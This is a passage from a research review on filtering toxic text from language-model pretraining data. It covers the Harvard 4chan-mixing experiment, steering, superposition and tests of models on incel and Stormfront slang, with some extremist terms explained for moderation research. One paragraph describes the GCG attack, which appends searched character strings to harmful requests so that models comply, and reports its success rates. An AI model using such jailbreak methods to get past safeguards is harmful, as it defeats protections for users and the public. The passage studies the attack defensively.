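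Human raters confirmed that the filter reduced abuse. Given 25 attempts at continuing a toxic prompt, the standard model produced at least one toxic continuation 87 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the model trained on the most heavily filtered text. But the team reduced the figure to 31 per cent without changing the corpus, by generating up to four continuations from the standard model and using a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one.

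### Harmless text that resembles abuse

Filtering also made the models worse at text that was not hostile. Welbl and colleagues tested them on tweets in African American English and white-aligned English. The standard model already predicted the African American English tweets less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model predicted those about women and men equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Of the most filtered model's outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

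Forum posts that explain an incel term, or argue against the outlook behind it, use the same vocabulary as abusive ones. Filtering would probably make a model worse at those posts too, but Welbl and colleagues did not test any forum.

An experiment with a filter aimed at ideology gives some idea of how much explanation and dissent filtering can remove. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short sentences typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, including one modelled on white supremacist talk. They added each sentence after the opening of every document and used a language model to calculate how naturally it followed. If a racist sentence followed naturally, the document probably shared its outlook, so they removed the document.

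Eleven colleagues then read a sample and judged 9.4 per cent of the documents marked for removal to be harmful and 83 per cent harmless. Another 5.9 per cent either explained a sensitive topic or argued against hateful views, compared with 0.8 per cent of the documents marked to be kept. So a filter designed to catch white supremacist writing also disproportionately caught writing about white supremacy and replies to it.

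After applying a word list, Ngo and colleagues set their final threshold to remove 3.7 per cent of the corpus. Models of 355 million parameters trained on the filtered text produced less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered data, but did slightly worse on two standard language modelling tests. In a follow-up with smaller models, the team checked whether the word list hurt scores only because the tests contained listed words. The unfiltered model still did better when they removed those examples. They did not test whether any of the models could identify toxicity.

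Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, report similar harm to minority language, but they applied four detoxification methods to a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), rather than filtering pretraining data. One method continued the model's training on non-toxic comments. Another changed its internal activations during generation to steer the text away from toxicity. A third adjusted its word probabilities using a second, smaller model. The last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

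Steering multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The third method has an adjustable strength. At zero strength, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues attribute these gaps to the labelled comments from which all four methods learn what counts as toxic. Annotators often misread African American English as offensive, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack, so the methods learn to treat both the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity.

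These results are evidence about what a model has learned about fringe forums but doesn't use. Three of the four methods leave GPT-2's parameters unchanged, so the model kept whatever it had learned in pretraining.

### Whether larger models behave the same way

No one appears to have published a larger version of the toxicity experiment by Longpre and colleagues in 2025 or 2026. The main results on how toxicity filtering affects a model's ability to identify toxic text still come from their models, which are small by current standards, and from DeepMind models of about the same size.

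Results from other models of about that size partly conflict with those of Longpre and colleagues. Soldaini and colleagues got better benchmark scores with the stricter toxicity threshold they tried for Dolma, whereas stricter filtering of C4 lowered question-answering scores. Dolma's filter deleted single sentences, while Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents, which may matter. Soldaini and colleagues also used models with 1.2 billion parameters and tested them without fine-tuning. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the disagreement is unresolved.

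The Dolma team tracked how well models trained with each toxicity filter predicted text from /pol/, Gab and the manosphere, but published the results only as curves and did not discuss them. The curves need careful reading. Magnusson and colleagues, who assembled the test text, found that perplexity on these three sources depends heavily on document length. Gab's short posts give a model little context and look hard to predict, while long 4chan threads look easy. Their published correlations also imply that their six models rank in the same order on /pol/ text as on a sample of Dolma's ordinary mixture. A good score on /pol/ may therefore partly reflect training on a wide range of sources.

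The closest recent work at larger scale is on filtering in general. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters for language, repetition and quality. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the raw sample than on any of five filtered versions, provided they trained for long enough. Large models also improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that training on all of Common Crawl without filtering could become the best choice at around 10^30 computing operations.

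If that holds for toxic text, larger models would lose more from its deletion because they could have learned more from it. But a larger model might also learn more from the journalism and research that pass the filter, which would reduce the loss. Mohri and colleagues did not test a toxicity filter, and they judged their models mainly by how well they predicted C4, educational web pages and machine-written textbook-style prose. The next section covers a separate experiment, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which added measured amounts of 4chan text to a corpus.

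## Models trained with added 4chan text

Unlike the filtering experiments, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested the effects of adding hostile text to a corpus. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard University mixed increasing amounts of 4chan text into C4, which its makers had already filtered. They expected this to make the base model more abusive, and wanted to know whether it would also make the abuse easier to suppress afterwards.

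The idea of adding 4chan text came from earlier findings that post-training bypasses what a model has learned about producing abuse without erasing it. Later training can bring the abuse back, even by accident. If the knowledge survives anyway, a developer might do better to strengthen it in pretraining, which would give post-training a clearer target.

### Entanglement and the toy experiment

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Many researchers think that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the more toxic a passage is, the further its activations lie along the "toxicity" direction. A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes a model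 harder to edit, because pushing activations along one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it.

Li and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. They give each feature *i* a direction *v_i* of length 1 and define its entanglement as

*E_i* = max |*v_i* · *v_j*|, over every other feature *j*.

The product *v_i* · *v_j* is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A feature's entanglement is therefore its overlap with its nearest neighbour. The formula ignores the sign because exactly opposite directions are as hard to edit separately as identical ones.

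For example, if three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5 and every feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If feature A is instead at 0 degrees, B at 20 and C at 100, A and B have an entanglement of 0.94, while C has 0.17. Moving the activations one unit along C barely affects A or B, but moving them one unit along A also moves them 0.94 units along B.

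To find out whether the amount of training data affects entanglement, the team trained networks with four layers and four dimensions on artificial sequences. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. Each generator could start on any of the four symbols, so there were 12 distinct sequences, and each counted as a feature. The team calculated that the average entanglement of 12 features in four dimensions cannot fall below √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. They then made one generator's sequences scarce to varying degrees and trained ten networks on each mixture.

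The features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. The scarce features began higher and fell sharply towards the same average as their share of the data grew. Li and colleagues inferred that toxicity, which is scarce in C4, may overlap with unrelated and more common concepts, so that suppressing it would damage those concepts too.

### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

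The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues gave every model the same amount of C4 and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice from different random starting points, for a total of 12 models. The 4chan text came from a published archive of three and a half years of posts on /pol/.

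Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so the models with more 4chan text trained on more text overall. To check whether this mattered, the team compared models at the same number of training tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan text to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan text, then fell to 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent. On eight other standard tests, the average score was 0.51 or 0.52 for every mixture. The 4chan text did no obvious harm to general knowledge, but scores this close to guessing are weak evidence.

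The base models identified toxicity better as the share of 4chan text rose. The team tested this by showing each model four worked examples and then asking whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no. They published the scores only as a curve, but the result still helps with a question Longpre and colleagues left open, because the benefit of toxic pretraining text also appeared here in models that simply answered a prompt.

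The researchers next looked for toxicity inside two of the models, one trained on C4 alone and the other trained with 25 per cent 4chan text. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Each model had 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They trained a probe for each head on four-fifths of 8,960 ToxiGen statements and tested it on the rest.

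The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the 4chan model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). The 4chan model also had more heads with very high probe accuracy, which is more useful because steering acts only on the best heads. However, the statistics compare many heads within only two models, so they can't establish that another pair of models would differ in the same way.

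Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and similar methods can produce plausible results even on networks with random, untrained parameters. Comparing two trained models removes any error that affects both equally, but testing a third, untrained model would have shown how much of the probes' accuracy came from training.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on comments collected by Jigsaw, then listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The C4 model's list includes "fool", "hate" and "Gay", while the 4chan model's includes "stupid", "mock", "dying", "Jew" and "Jews". Both models apparently associated toxicity with the names of groups that people abuse, as well as with abusive words. Neither list contains a recognisable piece of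 /pol/ slang, although most coined words could not have appeared whole because they would be split into several tokens.

### How steering works and what it costs

Steering, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues tried on GPT-2, shifts a model's activations as it generates text. Li and colleagues used a form of steering called inference-time intervention, which Li had earlier helped develop to make models more truthful. It selects the attention heads with the most accurate probes, 30 in this experiment. As the model generates each token, the method shifts those heads' activations along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The developer can choose the size of the shift.

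The team gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. They scored the output for toxicity with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100. To see whether steering damaged the models' general ability, they measured the models' loss on ordinary web pages from OpenWebText. Lower is better in every column of the table.

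| Training text | Intervention | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
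| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model on both tests. Weak steering reversed the order. On ToxiGen, it lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 16.3, while the C4 model still scored 36.3. Their losses were similar, at 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering left the C4 model above 16.3 and raised its loss to 2.88.

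The advantage was much smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the C4 model, at a slightly lower loss. With stronger steering, the advantage nearly disappeared. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model scored 13.3 at 2.88. This may be because the researchers used ToxiGen statements for their main probes. If the steering directions came from those probes, they were based on the same kind of text as the ToxiGen test, but not Real Toxicity Prompts.

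Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but the 4chan model lost much of its ability to predict ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the correct next token only about 54 per cent of the probability it had given before. With weak steering, the figure was about 97 per cent, so a developer could still use the model.

The prompting intervention was a short instruction to be respectful, unbiased and free from toxic content. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it made almost no difference to the C4 model but cut the 4chan model's toxicity score from 46.1 to 24.8, with no measurable increase in loss. A model can follow such an instruction only if it can identify to some extent what to avoid. The result is modest evidence that the added text improved the model's ability to identify toxicity as well as its response to a technical adjustment.

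The toxicity of the steered models fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 per cent, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues consider 10 per cent the best share for their small models and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. They chose it because it gave the best steered results on ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen scores in the table probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

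### Fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial prompts

Few developers steer commercial chatbots this way, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more in practice. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. They used general collections of instructions, coding tasks and rated answers.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, Real Toxicity Prompts |
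|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After fine-tuning, models trained with 10 per cent 4chan text were only slightly less toxic than those trained without it, scoring 37.6 on ToxiGen against 39.3, although fine-tuning first had to undo the higher toxicity of their base model. The difference was much larger after preference training, with ToxiGen scores of 27.5 and 38.9. The model with 4chan text also scored less than half as high on Real Toxicity Prompts, while its loss was almost the same, at 2.73 against 2.71. Adding 4chan text therefore helps with methods other than steering, but how much it helps depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

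The team also attacked some of the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82 per cent for the model with 10 per cent 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 per cent. That gap of 15 requests could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the C4 model's, and a less capable model may produce fewer harmful answers because it produces fewer coherent ones.

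### What the experiment left untested

This is the closest any known study has come to the missing comparison between models trained with and without text from a fringe forum. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model but tested neither on the forum itself, for example by having it define a word from /pol/, tell a joke from a threat in one of its threads, or predict new posts. ToxiGen's statements are machine-generated, so it contains no conversations between forum members. The models trained on 4chan text may have learned a good deal about /pol/ that these tests could not detect.

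It is also unclear which property of the 4chan text produced the results. The posts are abusive, but they are also short, informal and conversational, unlike much of C4. Comparison models trained with the same amount of polite forum text, or with hostile text that did not come from a forum, would have helped to separate the effects of these properties. The 4chan text came from a single board and made up 10 per cent of the corpus, about three times the share that all of Reddit had in Dolma after filtering. An ordinary web crawl would supply far less 4chan text, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a developer would gain by only relaxing a filter.

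Perspective, which was used to judge toxicity, tends to give harmless mentions of minorities higher toxicity scores. A steered model could therefore lower its score by avoiding those groups, and testing on OpenWebText would not necessarily reveal this. Li and colleagues didn't measure the loss on harmless text about minorities, where Xu and colleagues had found extra damage, or on harmless discussion of extremism.

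The models are small by current standards and were trained on only 20 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used nearly 300 times as many. The paper's introduction nevertheless promises "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. Its conclusion is more cautious and treats the choice of pretraining data as a matter for experiment. It also suggests testing whether excluding some kinds of text has unintended effects on role-play, which this experiment did not cover.

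### Follow-up studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with raw forum text and a larger model. In the closest test, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text judged safe. For the others, they added harmful web text that another language model had rewritten to explain the dangers or turned into examples of refusing a request. They introduced this material at the start of training, or after 20 or 60 per cent of it.

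With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Sam and colleagues also found that probes separated safe from harmful text slightly better when models saw the rewritten material earlier, and clearly better when the text also had warning tags. Both results fit the idea that a model needs to encounter harmful material to recognise it. But these models benefited from a sanitised version, so the results don't show that the material has to be raw. A model could learn from such a version that a forum is hateful without seeing how its members talk.

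Sam and colleagues cite the Harvard experiment in their introduction as evidence that removing harmful text makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The GCG results don't support that for unsteered models, since the C4 model complied slightly less often than the one trained with 4chan text. The Harvard evidence concerns how well suppression works, since the difference between the models appeared only when the researchers tried it.

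*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which examines how text about AI affects a model's later conduct, also reports results consistent with the view that some toxic text helps a model represent bad outputs. It adds that filtering remains useful in some settings, such as keeping specific technical knowledge out of a model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead estimates which training tokens make a model toxic and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model. Low toxicity therefore doesn't require extra 4chan text, and any case for adding it has to rest partly on what else the model learns from it.

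### Superposition and the findings on neurons

Li and colleagues explain their results by superposition. They propose that when a model trains on more toxic text, its direction for toxicity overlaps less with its directions for other concepts, so a developer can suppress toxicity with fewer side effects. They measured this overlap only in the toy networks. In the Olmo models they measured probe accuracy, which can improve without the toxicity direction moving away from any other concept's direction.

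The steering results give mixed support to the explanation. For each point of toxicity removed from the ToxiGen output, steering did less damage to the 4chan model, as the explanation predicts. But at the same medium or strong setting, the 4chan model's loss rose about twice as much as the C4 model's. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same setting may not be equivalent in the two models. Even with the added text, though, developers could not reduce toxicity as much as they liked without raising the model's loss.

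The toy networks may also exaggerate the crowding. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, measures superposition by averaging the same nearest-neighbour overlap across all features. According to the paper, the expected overlap between two random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so random directions in a large model are already nearly at right angles. By that rule, a typical overlap is about 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.03 in the 1,024 that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B. But a real model also has to fit in far more concepts, which offsets some of the extra room.

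Overlap between directions does not always cause problems. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), the angle between two directions is an incomplete measure without how often and how strongly the two concepts are active together. In the toy experiment, each sequence came from a single generator, but in /pol/ posts, insults and the names of ethnic groups constantly appear together. A model might learn to keep their directions close because that helps it predict the next word.

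*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that this kind of sharing depended on word frequency in a small network that compressed several thousand words into 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words shared space in a way that used their correlations, while the network filtered out interference for 4,073 others. More data about a concept could therefore change how it overlaps with others without reducing the overlap.

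Late in 2026, several researchers challenged the broader belief that language models pack unrelated concepts together. Much of the evidence for that belief came from neurons, units inside a model that each output a single number. Some seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known examples. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the estimate depends on what counts as a single job.

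Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They found that most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some had several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John".

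These findings weaken one premise of the superposition explanation, because Li and colleagues cite neurons that encode several unrelated concepts as a common sign of superposition. The findings don't settle whether toxicity overlaps with other concepts. The Harvard experiment steered attention heads, not neurons of this type. A direction can also combine the output of many neurons, so two directions built from the same neurons can overlap even if none of those neurons encodes unrelated concepts.

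Model size is another reason for caution, since the Goodfire figures come from models more than 30 times as large as Olmo-1B. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent, though that was still about twenty times as many neurons. The reply does not test the 90 per cent estimate, but its results suggest that small models use their neurons less selectively.

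Cammarata's essay also suggests a different explanation for the 4chan result. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, the neurons in smaller models covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger model had a separate neuron for each kind. Limited data might have a similar effect to limited model size, though Cammarata varied only the size. A model trained on C4 would then have a coarse concept of toxicity, perhaps one that grouped together insults, threats and any mention of race, and adding 4chan text would help separate them. Such a loss would matter to content moderators, because many moderation decisions depend on those distinctions.

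If superposition is responsible, suppressing toxicity in the C4 model should harm unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. If coarse categories are responsible, it should instead harm the model's handling of related subjects, such as harmless talk about race or sex. Li and colleagues measured only the overall loss on web pages, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons in open models generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that the same neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Comparing such neurons in models trained with and without 4chan text would show whether the added text gave a model new, more specific ones.

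### How often a model must see something

The 4chan experiment varied one broad concept, whereas *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers thousands of specific facts, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. For each of 25 relations, the researchers tested whether a single linear formula could turn the model's activations for the subject ("Miles Davis") into those for the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the formula to edit the subject's activations and recorded how often the model changed its answer to the intended one, such as "guitar".

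This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times the subject and answer appeared together in the training data. The formula worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether those appearances came early or late in training. Larger models seem to need fewer examples, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

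These thresholds are a poor fit for toxicity as a whole. The 20 billion tokens of C4 in the Harvard experiment would include more than two million documents with at least one toxic sentence, at the rate that the classifier in *What's In My Big Data?* flagged C4 documents. If a few thousand examples were enough for a concept this broad, the C4 model would already have had plenty. The added 4chan text must have supplied something besides a minimum number of examples, perhaps more varied or more concentrated abuse.

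The thresholds are more suggestive for slang. Suppose "foid" appears with an explanation 5,000 times in a crawl, and a filter removes four-fifths of those passages, leaving 1,000. If word meanings behaved like the facts in this study, OLMo-1B would fall well below its threshold, and OLMo-7B would be right at its own. That is a large assumption, because Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work. They also observed existing differences in frequency rather than creating them by adding or removing text.

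A model can still know a fact that falls below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, and the linear edit worked for just 44 per cent of the pairs. With five examples in the prompt, though, the model named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time. A model might likewise define a rare incel term correctly even if researchers could find no simple direction for it. Probes and steering could therefore underestimate what a model knows about a small community, and asking it directly would be a better test.

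Merullo and colleagues also reversed the calculation, using a model's internal structure to estimate how often a name appeared in its training data. In principle, this could help to show whether an open-weight model's unpublished training data contained much forum vocabulary. For names in relations new to the method, about 70 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, but some of the rest were far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 from her relation to Prince William and 131 from her relation to Prince Harry.

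## Tests of finished models on coded language

Researchers can also test a finished model directly by asking it what a community's words mean. *IYKYK*, by Christine de Kock and five colleagues, was the first large-scale test of this kind on extremist slang. It tested seven open-weight models on words from Incels.is and Stormfront. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 families, and most were from 2024. All seven are now far behind the leading models, so their scores apply only to that generation.

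One of the paper's examples is a post saying that a film is about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". On the forum, "roping" means suicide. "Going ER" means committing a mass murder aimed at women, after Elliot Rodger, who killed six people and injured 14 in 2014, as Gothard and colleagues recount. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, translated the post as being about average people forming romantic relationships and isolated intellectuals in extreme distress or rage. It got only "normies" right. A moderator who relied on this translation would have missed the references to suicide and murder.

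The same model correctly translated advice to "gymcel" to "looksmaxx" and "healthmaxx" as advice to exercise for one's looks and health. Those words contain recognisable English parts, whereas "roping" and "ER" give no clue to their meaning, and most readers associate "ER" with a hospital.

### The word lists and the three tasks

De Kock's team collected every public post on Incels.is and Stormfront up to November 2024, 19.4 million in all. Differences in post length and time span between the forums affect the results. The median post has 44 characters on Incels.is and 185 on Stormfront. Stormfront's posts go back to 2001, and those on Incels.is to 2017.

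A program ranked the words on each forum by how characteristic they were of its members, and the team kept the top 3,050 from each. For each forum, a doctoral researcher in sociology who specialised in the group then judged every word, with ten posts as examples. The main question was whether seeing the word in a neutral setting would make the researcher more likely to think the writer belonged to the community. The researchers accepted 1,401 words for Incels.is and 399 for Stormfront. Only one expert judged each full list, although in a pilot on 50 words per forum the experts agreed well with one of the paper's authors. The program dropped non-letter characters, so the lists omit symbols such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names.

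The models did three tasks zero-shot, meaning without training for them. For classification, a model classified a word as in-group language or not. For retrieval, it listed the in-group words in a whole post. For decoding, which only Llama 3.3 did, it defined a word. The experts marked 2,400 of these definitions as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The team also varied how much information the prompt included. The shortest prompt explained only what in-group language is. A longer one named the forum and its ideology. Another added one example post containing the target word, and a fourth added ten. For retrieval, the team compared only the first two prompts, because example posts would have revealed the target word.

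### Why the two best scores can't be compared

Llama 3.3 had the best classification scores, with an F1 of 80.0 for Incels.is and 64.4 for Stormfront. F1 depends on the share of in-group words in a list, and that share is very different in the two lists, so the gap may not mean that the model was much better at recognizing incel slang.

Consider a program that labels every word as in-group language. It finds all the in-group words, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply their share of the list, which is 1,401 / 3,050 = 0.459 for Incels.is and 399 / 3,050 = 0.131 for Stormfront. Since

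F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

this useless program scores about 63 on Incels.is and 23 on Stormfront. Llama beat it by 17 points on the first forum and by 41 on the second.

The same conclusion follows if, more realistically, a model finds 80 per cent of the in-group words and wrongly flags 17 per cent of the ordinary ones. On the Incels.is list, it flags about 1,121 words correctly and 280 wrongly, for an F1 of 80. On the Stormfront list, the same error rates produce 319 correct flags and about 450 wrong ones, and F1 falls to 55. Llama scored 64.4 on that list, so it may have recognised Stormfront's vocabulary as well as it recognised incel vocabulary, or better.

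Of the 1,401 incel words, 570 contain "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid", which makes them easy to spot. Without these words, the best score for Incels.is fell from 80.0 to 71.0. But removing them also makes in-group words a smaller share of the list, which alone would lower the imaginary model's score from 80 to about 75. The familiar word parts probably helped Llama, but by less than the nine-point drop suggests.

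Fuller instructions raised Llama's F1 by about ten points on both forums. Adding example posts mostly did not raise the models' scores further. With the examples, the models found more of the in-group words but also flagged more ordinary ones, perhaps because the prompt described the posts as coming from an extremist forum. A moderation system could also flag ordinary words if it treated everything from a suspect site as code.

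Retrieval scores were close to classification scores, which surprised the team because picking words out of a post should be harder. But the two tasks led to the same verdict on only 71 per cent of the incel words and 79 per cent of the Stormfront words, which suggests that many of the models' answers were close to guesses.

### How much context helps

Context made the biggest difference when Llama had to define words. It correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the incel words in the test with the shortest prompt, and 90.3 per cent with full instructions and ten posts. For Stormfront, it reached 73.5 per cent with ten posts, and most of the improvement came from the first post. These figures are plain percentages of in-group words, so the composition of the lists does not explain the gap between the forums.

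Post length may explain part of this pattern. A typical incel post is about eight words long, so one example gives little context, and ten give much more. A single Stormfront post usually contains a few full sentences. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's score is lower partly because its members rely more on acronyms and symbols. In their view, Stormfront's language is more often meant to conceal, while incel slang mainly signals membership.

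Llama's rise from 44.7 to 90.3 per cent combines the effect of seeing the posts with the effect of being told which forum the word came from, because the shortest prompt did not name the forum. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) separates these two kinds of help by asking models to define queer slang under four conditions, with or without an example sentence and with or without the information that the term is queer slang. The same design would show how much of Llama's improvement came from the posts themselves.

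Context can also mislead a model. All ten posts supplied for "apache" were about real helicopters, but the in-group meaning refers to a meme that mocks transgender people. When given little context, Llama tended to misread words that also have an ordinary meaning, such as "fob", a derogatory term for immigrants, and it sometimes took "-cel" to be short for "excelling".

Slang research often has trouble with words that also have ordinary meanings. Denitto and Savoldi searched a large set of Urban Dictionary entries for queer terms, and 58 per cent of the 3,184 sentences they found used the term in an unrelated sense, as with "bear" or "tea". A moderator who picked ten posts at random from a general website might therefore give the model mostly irrelevant examples.

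For many incel words, then, a user can make up for missing training text by putting forum posts in the prompt. This is easy for a forum's own moderators or a researcher with an archive, but not possible for a teacher who finds one strange message on a pupil's phone. The user also has to suspect that a word is coded before looking for examples, and words like "cope" and "cosmopolitan" look ordinary. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) addresses this problem with a benchmark for finding new dogwhistles on social media. Its method, which combines a language model with a measure of how similar sentences are in meaning, scored 2 to 20 F-score points higher than earlier methods, depending on the social media data.

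### Why acronyms resist inference

Another example in *IYKYK* is a post by a Stormfront member looking for a Klan group to join. The post opens with "Kigy" and ends with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama correctly expanded the greeting as "Klansman I greet you", but wrongly expanded the farewell as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

More posts using KLASP would not have helped much. A reader can work out what "gymcel" means because the sentences around it describe gyms and bodies, but a farewell can follow a post on any subject. Ten examples would show that Klan sympathisers sign off with KLASP, and perhaps that it has something to do with loyalty, but thousands of phrases fit those five letters. Llama's answer was wrong but had the right theme, which is about as much as a reader could infer from the posts.

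To give the correct phrase for an acronym, a model must have been trained on a text that spells it out. This could be a post by a Klan member or an outsider's glossary, such as the Anti-Defamation League's online database of hate symbols, which De Kock's team cites for the correct meaning. Filtering may therefore affect acronyms and words like "gymcel" differently. For an acronym, it matters most whether a few explanatory pages survive the filter. A model can learn what "gymcel" means from many ordinary posts, and a user can still supply some later if a filter has removed them from the corpus.

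### Earlier tests on dogwhistles

Before *IYKYK*, most tests of coded language were about dogwhistles. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dogwhistles and asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, what each one covertly meant. They tried 12 prompts, and one researcher checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

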